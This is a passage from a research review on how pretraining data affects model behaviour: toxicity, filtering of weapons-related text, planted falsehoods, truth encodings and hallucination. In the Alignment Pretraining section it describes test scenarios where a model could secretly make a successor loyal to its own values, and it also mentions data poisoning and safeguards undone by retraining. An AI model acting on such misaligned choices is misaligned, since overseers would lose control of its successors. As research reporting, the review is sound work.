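The 4chan model was more toxic than the clean model before these treatments but less toxic after every one of them. The benefit of steering peaked when 4chan made up 10 percent of the training data. At higher shares, the steered models became more toxic again, though they remained less toxic than the steered clean model. Li and colleagues advise developers to find the best share for their own models by experiment.

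They also tried labelling each training text as toxic or non-toxic and then prompting the model for non-toxic text. This scored 19.0 on ToxiGen and 30.1 on Real Toxicity Prompts. Weak steering of the 4chan model did better on both and worsened the model's predictions of ordinary web text less.

However, strong steering makes the models much worse at predicting web text, and it harms the 4chan model more than the clean one. It is fairer to compare medium steering of the 4chan model with strong steering of the clean model, because the two then predict web text about equally well. In that comparison, the 4chan model scores 8.2 on ToxiGen and the clean model 19.8, but on Real Toxicity Prompts they score 14.3 and 13.3, so the 4chan model's advantage disappears. The results for training on pairs of answers are more convincing, since the 4chan model improved much more than the clean model on both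 tests and predicted web text almost as well.

*Safety Pretraining* (2025) found a similar pattern for harmful requests. Models trained only on text that a filter rated safe were easier to trick into harmful answers. They became harder to trick when the training data also included unsafe text rewritten with careful context, examples of refusals, and explanations of why some content is harmful.

### Removing text related to weapons

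Anyone who downloads an open model can retrain it, and a little retraining is usually enough to undo its refusals. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues from EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford therefore tried to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model from the start. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens and measured the models' knowledge with multiple-choice questions on biology that is harmless in itself but related to biological weapons.

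The filter had two steps. Software first flagged every document that contained at least two terms from a list of about 6,000. A small classifier could then check the flagged documents and keep the harmless ones. The strong version of the filter skipped the second step and removed 8.42 percent of documents from the main stage of training and 9.36 percent from a shorter final stage. The weak version used the classifier only in the final stage, where the filter removed 4.96 percent. Filtering took less than 1 percent of the computation used for training.

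The unfiltered model scored 43.6 percent and the weakly filtered one 33.9 percent on questions that other models could not guess from the answer options alone. Random guessing would score 25 percent. The filtered models did no better than chance on a harder version, in which the models never saw the options side by side. Filtering had little effect on other abilities. The weakly filtered model scored 44.7 percent on the general knowledge test MMLU, compared with 45.7 percent for the unfiltered model, and scored slightly higher than it on three tests of common sense and reading.

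The researchers then trained the filtered models on 300 million tokens of the kind of papers they had removed, but the models still knew less than the unfiltered one. By contrast, a safeguard added after pretraining failed even when the researchers retrained the model on ordinary Wikipedia text. *Deep Ignorance*, EleutherAI's blog post about the work, concludes that developers should worry more about removing too little than too much.

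Anthropic ran a similar experiment with text on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, tested six ways of finding such text. A large model following written instructions did best on model-written test documents, but running it on a whole corpus would have cost too much. They chose a small model trained on labelled examples, which did nearly as well. Adding the large model as a second check made the filter worse, and models trained on the resulting data scored slightly higher on the harmful questions than models trained on unfiltered text. Real web pages probably differ too much from the test documents. A truth filter that does well on model-written examples could fail on real text for the same reason.

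The chosen filter lowered accuracy on the harmful questions from 33.7 to 30.8 percent. Chen and colleagues report this as a 33 percent reduction because guessing gives 25 percent, and the filter removed 2.9 of the model's 8.7 points above that. Scores on harmless tests did not fall significantly. The team does not say what share of the corpus it removed.

Filtering has clear limits. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 new questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. Without the abstracts, the filtered models did little better than guessing, but with the right abstract in the prompt they did almost as well as the unfiltered model. A filtered model with web search could therefore look up much of what it had not learned. It might also work some of it out. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists as an open question whether dangerous abilities can emerge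 from harmless text.

The missing knowledge may also be easier to restore than the result with 300 million tokens suggests. In *DETER* (2026), a model trained without medical text needed only about 100,000 tokens from PubMed to predict medical articles as well as an unfiltered model did. But predicting an article's style and vocabulary is easier than answering questions about its content, so both results can be right.

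### Replacing dangerous text with false text

O'Brien and colleagues also tested whether false technical text would protect a model better than no text at all. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write two versions of the biology papers. One changed names, numbers and technical terms so that a non-expert would not easily notice the errors. The other replaced the content with garbled school biology. The researchers mixed the rewritten papers into the data for the final stage of training.

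The false papers slightly slowed the recovery of knowledge during retraining, as measured by multiple-choice questions. On the other tests, they did not help and often raised the filtered models' scores. The researchers suspect that even false papers made the models more familiar with biological concepts, which helped them guess. They also suspect that the errors were inconsistent across papers, because Claude rewrote each one separately. That fits the finding of Slocum and colleagues, who planted false beliefs with thousands of documents that were consistent with each other.

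### Text about AI systems

Pretraining corpora contain a great deal about AI, from science fiction to research on deceptive models. If most of it describes AI systems that deceive people or seize power, a model told that it is an AI may behave the same way. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* with four models of 6.9 billion parameters. They trained one on ordinary web text and another on web text from which a keyword filter had removed most discussion of AI, about 9 percent of the documents. They trained the other two on ordinary web text plus model-written documents, about 1 percent of the total, that described AI systems in high-stakes situations. The AI systems behaved badly in one model's added documents and well in the other's.

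Each test question described a situation and offered two actions, one of them misaligned, such as secretly making a successor loyal to the model's own values. The table shows how often the models chose the misaligned action. The documents matched the situations in the questions drawn from articles, but not the situations in the questions drawn from a textbook.

| Training text | Article questions | Textbook questions | Article questions after post-training |
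|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% | 34% |
| Most AI discussion removed | 31% | 22% | 28% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% | 21% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% | 9% |

Removing discussion of AI improved the model's choices, but adding good examples improved them far more. Many of those examples were written as news articles or research papers about events that never happened, so a strict filter for truth would have deleted them.

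The model trained on documents about badly behaved AI made the most misaligned choices before post-training, but afterwards it made fewer than the model trained on ordinary web text. Tice and colleagues suggest that, as with the 4chan result, post-training may suppress a behaviour more easily if the model has already learned it clearly. Timing also seems to matter, because when the team added such documents only in the last 1 percent or so of pretraining, the model still chose the misaligned action 43 percent of the time after post-training.

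Choosing between two options is also very different from acting in the world. The ordinary model's 45 percent is close to the 50 percent expected from guessing. Adding the documents about well-behaved AI lowered average scores on seven ability tests by 2 to 4 percentage points. The team trained each version only once, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

### Knowledge and behaviour

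O'Brien and colleagues propose an explanation for the apparent conflict. Technical facts are precise, and a model can learn them only from a small share of its training text, so it does not learn them if that text is removed. Writing an insult or agreeing to a harmful request takes no special knowledge, and a model can pick up such behaviour from many places, including a few examples in a prompt. Post-training then has to suppress the behaviour, which may be easier if the model has learned to recognise it.

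Researchers attacked two models from the *Safety Pretraining* project, one trained on unfiltered text and the other on text filtered to remove toxic and harmful content. The filtered model was only slightly harder to retrain into harmful behaviour, and it was much more vulnerable to prompts containing examples of harmful answers. Image generators show a similar weakness. In *No Safe Dose* (2026), a generator trained on no unsafe images still produced them 16.6 percent of the time, and further training on entirely safe images raised this to 25.3 percent.

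A result from Rathi and Radford (2026) fits less neatly. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, they removed medical passages from training documents and kept the rest. Their largest filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with less than one 7,000th of the computation. Yet when they trained the models to refuse medical questions, the filtered models learned to do so better than the unfiltered one. A model can evidently learn to recognise a subject it knows almost nothing about, perhaps because the subject looks unfamiliar. However, recognising a medical question is easier than recognising a veiled insult or a wrong dose.

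The evidence therefore supports removing text about a subject when the developer wants a model to have no knowledge of it. When the model has to recognise something and respond well, the evidence supports keeping some examples, preferably with an explanation. Most of this evidence comes from models with fewer than 7 billion parameters, and larger models may behave differently.

### From toxicity to falsehood

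If training on 4chan posts helps a model avoid abuse, training on false statements might help it avoid falsehood, though there are good reasons to doubt this. Li and colleagues mention that developers commonly exclude dishonest content, but they tested only toxicity and left other properties to future research.

Toxicity usually shows in the words. When the team listed the 50 tokens closest to the toxicity direction, about 6 were toxic in the clean model and about 11 in the 4chan model. *Detoxification for LLM* (2026) notes that ToxiGen includes statements that are toxic only by implication. But someone who knows the language and its speakers' common prejudices can usually recognise even these without looking anything up.

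"Otterby has 40,000 inhabitants" and "Otterby has 52,000 inhabitants" differ only in the number, and neither sentence shows which is wrong. In the earlier example, seventy pages gave the old population and thirty the new one. Adding a hundred more pages with the old number would raise the probability of the wrong answer from 70 to 85 percent, without teaching the model to recognise outdated figures. Steering could correct this only if the model had another sign that the number was wrong, such as the type of page it appears on or a conflict with other facts. Experiments with contradictory answers test when models learn to use such signs.

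The analogy works better for falsehoods labeled as false in the text. The blog post about Otterby, for example, includes the story of the dog in the bridge, followed by a denial. This resembles the rewritten unsafe text in *Safety Pretraining*, because the model gets the bad example together with what is wrong with it. A model that had never been trained on such a page might well accept the story if a user repeated it in a prompt, just as the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* used biology they had never learned when it was supplied in the prompt.

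The success of *Deep Ignorance* is not good evidence for deleting falsehoods either. Its filter selected documents by subject, not by whether they were correct. The researchers could also delete many harmless documents, because they wanted the model to know as little as possible about the whole subject. But someone who wants a model to know the population of Otterby cannot delete every page that mentions it.

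Deletion is more promising for a specific, already identified falsehood that appears on few pages, such as a planted claim about a drug. As with a technical fact, the model is unlikely to learn it from the rest of the corpus.

Developers can also rewrite bad text instead of deleting it. *Generative Data Refinement* (2025) used Gemini Pro 1.5 to rewrite messages from 100,000 4chan discussions, aiming to remove the abuse and keep any useful facts. The model could remove an insult without knowing whether the rest of the message was true. But it would have to find the new census figure before it could correct the population on an old page about Otterby, and it could make the same mistakes as any other automated fact-checker.

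## Models trained on contradictory answers

A model can often recognise a false statement only from signs outside the statement, such as the kind of page it appears on. Several researchers have trained models on a mix of true and false answers to find out when models learn to use these signs, and whether they must be trained on falsehoods to do so.

### Learning which writers are right

Joshi and colleagues propose that models group truthful writers together, an idea they call the persona hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, a model infers from the preceding text what kind of writer it is imitating, and it can connect truthful writers on different subjects only if their writing has something in common.

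To test the first part, they gave the language model Alpaca a set of questions from TruthfulQA and recorded its activations as it read them. They trained linear probes on these activations to predict, before Alpaca answered, whether its answer would be truthful. The best probe's F1 score was about 65 percent, which is better than guessing. Probes that used only the standard instruction before each question did no better than guessing. The wording of a question, such as a false assumption in it, may therefore affect which sort of writer the model imitates.

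To test the second part, they trained small models on equations, each labelled with the name of an invented writer. Each operation symbol had a true meaning and a false one. If a symbol truly meant addition and falsely meant subtraction, a writer who was right about it would give 5 for 3 and 2, and one who was wrong would give 1. In one version of the data, some writers were nearly always right and others nearly always wrong. In the other, each writer was right about some symbols and wrong about others, with little overlap between writers.

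The team also included writers who used only three of the four symbols during training, then tested how the model predicted they would use the fourth. In the version with consistently truthful writers, the model predicted that a writer who had been right about three symbols would be right about the fourth. In the other version, it predicted that even the most truthful of these writers would be wrong, because the most similar writer in the training data was wrong about that symbol.

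In the version with truthful writers, the activations just before the answer contained both the true and the false result. Probes recovered the true one at least 92 percent of the time and the false one at least 79 percent of the time, far more often than they recovered the result of an unrelated operation. Joshi and colleagues conclude that the model computes both answers and then outputs the one that fits the writer. This could explain why a little post-training can make a model much more truthful. Training Alpaca on a fifth of TruthfulQA worked as well as training it on four fifths.

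But real web pages often don't name their author, and nobody knows which features models use to group writers. If the main feature is a formal style, a propagandist can copy it. The hypothesis also implies that a model cannot give true answers about a subject if its corpus contains only falsehoods about it.

### A hidden variable for truth

A model might also learn to separate true from false text without cues from names or style. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) presents a minimal setting in which this could happen. Each training example has four tokens: a subject, its attribute, a second subject and its attribute. An example might be "capital of France / Paris / Churchill's nationality / British", with each part counting as one token.

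A variable hidden from the model determines whether the example is true. With probability ρ, both attributes are correct. Otherwise, the program draws both at random. Errors therefore come in pairs, so if an example gives Lima as the capital of France, that is good evidence that its nationality for Churchill is random too.

The benefit of noticing this is easy to calculate. Suppose there are A possible attributes and the model has memorized all the correct ones. If it ignores the first pair, the best it can do for the last token is to give the correct attribute the probability α = ρ + (1 − ρ)/A and each wrong one β = (1 − ρ)/A. Its average penalty is then

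−α log α − (A − 1)β log β.

If it infers the hidden variable from the first pair, it can predict the correct attribute with certainty in true examples, for a penalty of zero. In false examples, it can give every attribute the probability 1/A, for a penalty of log A. Its average penalty is therefore only (1 − ρ) log A. As A grows, the difference between the two penalties approaches

H(ρ) = −ρ log ρ − (1 − ρ) log(1 − ρ),

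which is called the binary entropy of ρ. With logarithms to base 2, the unit is the bit. For 512 attributes and 99 percent true examples, the penalty falls from 0.170 to 0.090 bits, so the saving of 0.080 is already close to the limit.

| Share of true examples | Saving from inferring the hidden variable |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1 bit |
| 98% | 0.141 bits |
| 99% | 0.081 bits |
| 99.9% | 0.011 bits |
| 100% | 0 |

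Ravfogel and colleagues then trained small models on such examples, 99 percent of them true. Within the first 1,000 batches, the models memorized the correct attributes and gave them even in false examples. After about 7,500 batches, or a million examples, linear probes could suddenly separate true examples from false ones. At about the same time, the models began using this distinction to imitate unreliable text more closely, giving the correct second attribute a lower probability when the first was wrong.

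The simplest version of the model adds together vectors for the first subject and its attribute, which largely cancel if the two match. A standard step called normalization then rescales the total, which also includes the prediction for the second attribute, to a fixed length. After a mismatch, the leftover vectors take up much of that length, so the prediction makes up less of it and the model is less confident than after a match.

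### Training without any falsehoods

The encoding of truth took longer to appear when the share of true examples rose to 99.9 percent, and it did not appear at 100 percent. However, a simplified version of the model did develop the encoding when trained only on true examples, and could then recognise false ones, so a model may not always need to see falsehoods in training.

The two versions differ in their attention, the part of a model that controls how much it draws on each earlier token. The simplified version gave every earlier token equal weight, while the full version could learn how much weight to give each one. When every example was true, the first pair gave no information about the second, so the full version learned to ignore the first. True examples were enough for the models to learn the facts needed to spot an error, but false examples made it useful to keep comparing earlier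 statements with those facts.

These models had just one to three layers and were trained only on lists of facts. In real text, earlier statements help predict later ones in many other ways, so a model trained on it might not lose the ability even if every statement were true. Nobody has tested this on a large corpus, and no large corpus without falsehoods is available for such a test.

### Evidence from larger models

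Ravfogel and colleagues looked for the same behaviour in Llama-3-8B, an ordinary pretrained model. They had it complete true sentences about the languages people speak. The correct answer was 4.55 times less probable after two false sentences of the same kind than after two true ones. Linear probes separated true sentences from false ones with more than 95 percent accuracy in the middle and later layers. Shifting the activations in one layer towards the true side usually made the correct answer more probable, even after false sentences.

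The ability developed gradually in another model, Pythia-6.9B, based on copies saved during its pretraining. Between step 20,000 and step 143,000, the share of facts it completed correctly rose from 66 to 88 percent, and a probe's score for detecting a false context rose from 0.75 to 0.83, where 0.5 is guessing. The team found no evidence that normalization creates the encoding in Pythia, so large models may well use another mechanism.

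In the four-token examples, an attribute is "true" only in the sense that it follows its subject most often in the training data. If seventy pages give Otterby's old population and thirty give the new one, a model that learned this kind of truth would treat the old number as true. Like Knowledge-Based Trust, it might also treat the thirty up-to-date pages as less reliable on other subjects.

### Do falsehoods occur together?

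The explanation depends on falsehoods clustering in real text, because otherwise one false statement would not help a model predict the next. Ravfogel and colleagues support this assumption with a dataset in which people judged whether events mentioned in a text certainly happened, possibly happened or certainly did not happen. They treat events with the last label, 2.1 percent of those they counted, as false statements. Among pairs of events from the same document, both had this label 0.09 percent of the time, about twice the 0.044 percent expected by chance.

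However, the label does not mean that a statement is false. Li, Peng and colleagues (2024), who built the dataset and describe it in *MAVEN-FACT*, told annotators to judge each event from the text alone. If an article correctly states that Otterby's council did not demolish the bridge, the demolition is labelled as certain not to have happened. If another article wrongly states that the engineer walled up his dog, the walling-up is labelled as certain to have happened. The statistic therefore shows that events described as not having happened tend to appear together, as they would in an article about a cancelled festival.

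The source of the documents makes them even less suitable. Ravfogel and colleagues call them news articles, but they come from *MAVEN*, an earlier dataset that Wang, Wang and colleagues (2020) compiled from Wikipedia. Wikipedia has many editors, which makes it a poor place to look for unreliable writers.

The assumption is still plausible, because the low accuracy scores of gossip sites in Dong and colleagues' study suggest that errors cluster by site. But nobody appears to have measured how strongly they cluster in a training corpus, which would determine how much a model gains from learning this pattern.

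### Random errors and consistent errors

In Ravfogel and colleagues' experiments, all false answers were random, but real falsehoods often follow a pattern, as when many pages repeat the same myth. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, compared the two kinds by training models on 5,000 mathematics problems, each appearing once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. In one corpus, the errors were random. In another, they were coherent, following one false rule for each type of problem.

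Researchers usually test whether a model prefers the truth by comparing the probability of the correct answer with that of one wrong answer. This exaggerates the preference when there are many possible errors. Suppose half the pages about Otterby give the right population and the other half are spread evenly over ten wrong numbers. A model that copies these frequencies gives the right number a probability of 50 percent and each wrong one 5 percent. The right number would be ten times as likely as the wrong one in every comparison, but the model would still answer wrongly half the time.

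Krestnikov therefore adds up the probabilities of all the errors that the program could have produced:

share = P(correct) / (P(correct) + sum of P(error) over all possible errors).

Each problem appears once with a correct answer and once with a wrong one, so a model that copies frequencies would answer correctly exactly 50 percent of the time, however many different errors are possible. In the table of results, "pairwise wins" is how often the model rated the correct solution above the wrong one that appears in the corpus.

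| Parameters | Random errors: pairwise wins | Random errors: share | One false rule: share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 71.7% | 18.6% | 43.5% |
| 12 million | 84.1% | 31.6% | 45.8% |
| 26 million | 89.2% | 44.1% | 46.4% |
| 86 million | 87.4% | 59.0% | 48.8% |

With random errors, only the largest of these models preferred the correct answers, and by 9 points rather than the 37 that the pairwise test suggests. Small models give some probability to answers that never appeared in training, which lowers their shares, so a low share doesn't mean that they preferred falsehoods. When Krestnikov trained a 3.5-million-parameter model on similar problems with only correct solutions, its share was still only 64.1 percent, compared with 99.7 percent for an 86-million-parameter model.

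With one false rule, no model gave the correct solution the higher probability on more than half of the problems. The shares are slightly below 50 percent mainly because the false solutions were a little shorter, and shorter texts tend to be more probable. On problems where both solutions had the same length, the largest model's share was 49.3 percent.

Krestnikov got a similar result with 20,000 paragraphs from Wikipedia. He made a false copy that replaced each name consistently, so France always became Japan and Paris always became Tokyo. Models trained on an equal mix of the original and false paragraphs preferred the original version of new paragraphs in only 46 to 49 percent of pairs. The pairwise test is fair here because each paragraph has only one false version.

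The one exception was a false rule that added a fixed amount to the first multiplication in a problem and left the remaining steps correct. With this rule, the 86-million-parameter model gave the right answer a share of 55.6 percent. Krestnikov has no tested explanation for this, so it is unclear exactly which consistent errors a model will accept.

The frequency of a consistent error strongly affects whether models prefer it. When the false rule supplied 60 percent of the solutions, models preferred the false answer in 72 percent of pairs, and when it supplied 80 percent, they preferred it in 90 percent. Random errors did less damage. With four random errors for every correct solution, the correct answer had a share of 36 percent, whereas copying frequencies would have given it 20 percent.

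The effect that makes pairwise tests misleading is useful in practice, because an assistant often gives its most probable answer. If seventy pages about Otterby gave seventy different wrong numbers and thirty gave the right one, a model that copied frequencies would assign a probability of 30 percent to the right number and 1 percent to each wrong one, so its most probable answer would be correct. In Krestnikov's tests, the 86-million-parameter models solved 52.8 percent of problems after training with random errors and 35.5 percent after training with a false rule.

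These corpora contain no clue to which solutions are reliable. Some of Joshi and colleagues' equations also followed consistent false rules, but each equation came with a writer's name, and the model learned which rule each writer followed. A model may therefore be able to keep a coherent falsehood separate from the truth if the falsehood comes from a recognisable source, though it will still repeat the falsehood when imitating that source.

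### Errors that a model can predict

An earlier version of Krestnikov's paper explained the results by compression. Predicting text well is mathematically equivalent to compressing it well. A model can store a correct rule once, but it has to store every random error separately. If this explains the preference for truth, the model should favor the correct rule more strongly when the false rule takes more information to store.

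Krestnikov tested this with false rules that used tables of 1, 4, 16 or 64 numbers. When he compared the correct answer with only the error in the corpus, the correct answer's share rose from 55.6 percent with the smallest table to 71.8 percent with the largest, as the theory predicted. When he counted all possible errors, the share fell from 55.6 to 51.3 percent. The models had not learned the larger tables, so they spread their probability over many wrong answers. In another experiment, using two false rules instead of one raised pairwise wins from 47 to 79 percent but left the share at 48 percent. Krestnikov has withdrawn the claim that compression explains the preference, though it remains in the paper's title.

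Whether the model can predict which error will appear does seem to matter. Krestnikov tested this on models with 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters, using the same set of about 17 possible errors per problem. When the program chose among them at random, the correct answer's share was 54 to 57 percent. When the last digit of a number in the problem determined the error, through a fixed table of ten entries, the share fell to 43 to 45 percent. When the choice depended on all the numbers in a way that no model learned, the share was 53 to 56 percent.

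A share below 50 percent may mean that the models moved towards the false system or only that they became less sure of the arithmetic, and Krestnikov's saved results cannot show which. It does not show that the models adopted the false system. In a 474-million-parameter model, the correct answer was still nearly twice as probable as the particular error that the rule selected.

These results come from small models and mostly from one kind of mathematics. A 413-million-parameter model with an older design showed almost no preference for the truth even with random errors (51.2 percent), so a model's design may matter too. Krestnikov makes no claims about commercial models.

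### What is true and what sounds true

Some falsehoods also fit what a model has already learned, so they sound true. The test by Wen and colleagues that showed models gaining and losing the ability to tell what is true from what sounds true used 277 common misconceptions, such as "Frogs are reptiles", and 287 surprising truths.

The pattern appeared in two families of models, Olmo 3 and Apertus, with up to 70 billion parameters. An arithmetic test in the same study shows how abrupt such changes can be. The answers to the example problems ran 1, 2, 3 and so on, and the model had to solve the next problem instead of continuing the sequence. The 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model answered correctly 81 percent of the time after 2.17 trillion training tokens, 0 percent after 2.19 trillion, and 81.7 percent after 2.21 trillion. Its scores on ten ordinary benchmarks stayed stable throughout pretraining.

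Wen and colleagues ruled out several technical causes of the swings. A single further training step barely changed the models' answers, and averaging five saved copies of a model reduced the swings but did not remove them. They suspect that general methods and shallow habits compete for a model's limited capacity, and that the most recent training text affects which one the model uses. In a small experiment, they chose training text that had favoured one or the other in the original run. This made the arithmetic results steadier, in the intended direction, but the researchers did not try it on the test of truth.

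These swings make it harder to tell whether cleaner data helps. If a developer trains one model on filtered text and another on unfiltered text, then tests only one saved copy of each, they could easily mistake a swing for an effect of the filter. The swings also cast some doubt on the probes used with Llama-3-8B. The false sentences in that test replaced the language a person speaks with another one, and many of them probably sounded false, so a probe could do well on them by detecting implausibility.

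### Changing the training objective

A developer could change how a model learns from wrong answers instead of removing them. Ordinary training rewards a model for using anything in the preceding text that helps predict the next token. If the recorded answer to a question is wrong, a remark that hints at this answer can predict it better than the question does, so the model learns to follow hints.

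*CausalNTP* (Arpit, 2026) proposes an objective that discourages this. The method shows the model two versions of each question, one with an irrelevant sentence added and one that also includes a hint at a wrong answer. It trains the model to predict the recorded answer to the first version as usual, and penalizes the model when its prediction for the second version differs from its prediction for the first.

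Arpit tested the method by training Llama-3.1-8B on 7,373 school mathematics problems. In some runs, he replaced the solutions to 10 percent of the problems with only a wrong answer, off by one or two. When all the training answers were right, he used a simpler version of the method. The table shows how many new problems the models solved. The distracting text was either irrelevant or hinted at a wrong answer.

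| Training answers | Method | Plain problems | Problems with distracting text |
|---|---|---|---|
| All right | Ordinary | 74.3% | 60.2% |
| All right | CausalNTP | 73.0% | 70.6% |
| 10% wrong | Ordinary | 55.5% | 44.1% |
| 10% wrong | CausalNTP | 62.9% | 59.9% |

Correcting the wrong answers helped much more than changing the objective on plain problems, and about as much on problems with distracting text. Doing both gave by far the best results on problems with distracting text, so the new objective does not replace clean data.

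The type of error mattered here too. Arpit first changed one operation in a solution and carried the mistake through to the end. The model was surprisingly robust to this, even when a very large share of the solutions were wrong. The bare wrong answers included no working, so some of the damage may have come from teaching the model to skip it.

Arpit tested the method by further training an assistant on questions and answers, and has not tried it on a pretraining corpus. The theory behind the method also assumes that errors are random. If the training data always gave the same wrong answer to a question, the model would learn that answer without any hint, and the objective would then train the model to keep giving it.

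### Which falsehoods to remove first

These results make scattered errors on well-covered subjects a low priority for a developer with a limited budget. If a hundred pages give the date of a battle and five contain different typing errors, the model will learn the right date without any cleaning, and a checker that deletes some correct pages along with the errors could do more harm than good. This does not apply to obscure facts, because if only one page gives the date and it is wrong, the training data has no correct answer for the model to learn.

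Organised falsehood deserves more attention, because the training objective does little or nothing to correct it and repetition reinforces it. It includes deliberate poisoning and honest mistakes that many pages share. Otterby's old population is an example, since all seventy outdated pages give the same number. Automated checkers are likely to miss such errors, so finding them takes other evidence, such as a new census or a record showing that many pages copied one source.

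Developers have little reason to fear making a corpus too clean. The earlier calculation's checker, which was 95 percent accurate, still left about 0.1 percent of claims false. At that level, the small models in Ravfogel and colleagues' experiments still learned to separate true claims from false ones, although the benefit of doing so was about a twelfth as large. Developers could also supply examples of falsehoods in post-training, however few remained in the corpus.

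However, the surviving falsehoods would include many popular errors. If models benefit from some exposure to falsehood, as they did from exposure to 4chan posts, pages that refute false claims would be a safer source.

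## Accurate training text and honest answers

A model trained on a corpus with no false statements would still say false things. Some of the reasons are mathematical and concern pretraining, and others concern how developers test and post-train their models.

### Why a model trained only on truths invents facts

Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, studied facts that follow no rule, such as birthdays or what somebody ate for lunch last Tuesday. A model can work out that 17 is less than 252,395 without having read it, but it can't work out a stranger's birthday from other text. Kalai and Vempala proved that calibrated language models must sometimes invent such facts, producing the plausible false statements that researchers call hallucinations.

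The proof applies to calibrated models. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on 30 percent of the days when she forecasts a 30 percent chance of rain. A language model is calibrated, roughly speaking, if the statements to which it assigns a high probability turn up in real text as often as that probability implies. Pretraining pushes models towards calibration, because a model that gives a group of statements too much probability overall can lower its penalty by giving them less.

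Suppose an error-free corpus mentions a woman called Ada Finch but never gives her birthday. After the words "Ada Finch was born on", a model trained on it can do no better than give each of the 365 dates the same probability. If it writes a date, it will be wrong 364 times in 365. "I don't know" would be true, but biographies rarely continue that way, so a model that imitates them rarely writes it.

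How often this happens depends on how many facts the corpus leaves out, which a method of Alan Turing's can estimate. Suppose a corpus contains ten statements of birthdays: six about a footballer, two about the mayor and one each about two shopkeepers. Two of the ten statements, or 20 percent, give a birthday that appears only once, so Turing's method estimates a 20 percent chance that the next birthday statement from the same source will be about someone new. A calibrated model will write about new people equally often, and will have to guess their birthdays. It may well have learned the shopkeepers' birthdays, which are counted here only because they help estimate how many others are missing.

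Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extended the result to models that answer questions and can say "I don't know". With probability of at least 99 percent,

error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ.

Here s is the share of training examples that answer a question found nowhere else in the data, E is the number of possible wrong answers, N is the number of training examples, and δ measures how far the model is from calibrated. For birthdays, E is 364. With a billion examples, an s of 20 percent and a perfectly calibrated model, the error rate is at least 20 − 0.5 − 0.5, or about 19 percent. The same theorem shows that some calibrated model can keep the rate to about 20 percent, so this bound is close to the best possible. With 10 million examples, the bound falls to about 15 percent.

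The theorem assumes that the training text is free of errors, that each answer is random and independent of the others, and that users' questions resemble those in the training data. Errors in the text or unfamiliar questions would normally lead a model to make more mistakes. It can make fewer when the answers follow a pattern. For example, it can correctly guess the lunch of someone who always eats the same thing.

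The paper also gives a more general reason, which is that writing true statements is at least as hard as recognising them. Imagine a test in which half the statements are true ones from the training source and half are random falsehoods. The model accepts a statement if it gives it a probability above 1/E. Kalai and colleagues prove that

error rate when writing ≥ 2 × error rate on the test − V/E − δ,

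where V is the number of valid answers. If the model accepts a falsehood, it must also write that falsehood fairly often. If it rejects many true statements, calibration forces it to write unlikely statements just as often, and most of those are false. For Ada Finch, the model gives every date a probability of 1/365, which is below 1/364, so it rejects them all. It therefore fails half the test, and the formula gives an error rate of at least 1 − 1/364, or 99.7 percent.

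However, the theorem about one-off facts does not explain some of the best-known hallucinations. Kalai and Vempala mention lawyers who were fined $5,000 for citing court cases that a chatbot had invented. Chatbots also commonly invent books and articles, even though real publications usually appear on many pages, which gives a model several chances to learn them. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does.

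The theorem means that removing falsehoods from a corpus does not address one cause of false answers. Deleting a true page by mistake can make the problem worse, for example if it was the only page that gave someone's birthday. Adding reliable records of obscure facts would help more.

### Tests that reward guessing

Even so, hallucination isn't inevitable in a finished assistant. A program that looks up answers in a database and otherwise replies "I don't know" would never hallucinate, though it would not be calibrated in the sense of the theorem. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* points out that models can also abstain. Post-training can teach them to do this without changing what they know. Du, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* that models store facts in nearly the same places before and after post-training.

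Kalai and colleagues argue that models still guess because most tests reward it. A typical test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a model that is only 10 percent sure of an answer scores higher on average by guessing. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for admitting uncertainty, and the tenth gave little. Since developers choose data, methods and finished models partly by such scores, a model that guesses has an advantage over one that abstains.

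The proposed remedy is to deduct points for errors and to state the deduction in the question. If a model should answer only when its confidence is above t, a wrong answer should lose t/(1 − t) points, which is 3 points for t = 75 percent. At 60 percent confidence, the model's expected score from answering is 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points, so it should abstain. At 80 percent, the expected score is 0.2 points, so it should answer.

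In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (the *Nature* version), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tried this on 4,326 factual questions. They used a simple method of reducing hallucination, in which a model answers twice and abstains if the answers disagree. The table shows the results when the questions did not mention scoring.

| Model | Right, one answer | Right, with check | Wrong, one answer | Wrong, with check |
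|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 28% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 44% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 47% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 30% | 20% |

The check removed between a third and two thirds of the wrong answers, but a developer who looked only at the share of right answers would reject it. When the questions stated the scoring rule, the check improved every model's score at every penalty, including zero. The result at zero is less impressive than it sounds, because in that case the team had the model choose the better of its two answers instead of abstaining.

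Stating a penalty for wrong answers did not make the models cautious enough, either. When the penalty was 3 or 9 points, all four scored below zero without the check, so they would have done better by never answering. The trial shows that different scoring would favour a more careful method, but it does not measure how much existing benchmarks have contributed to hallucination.

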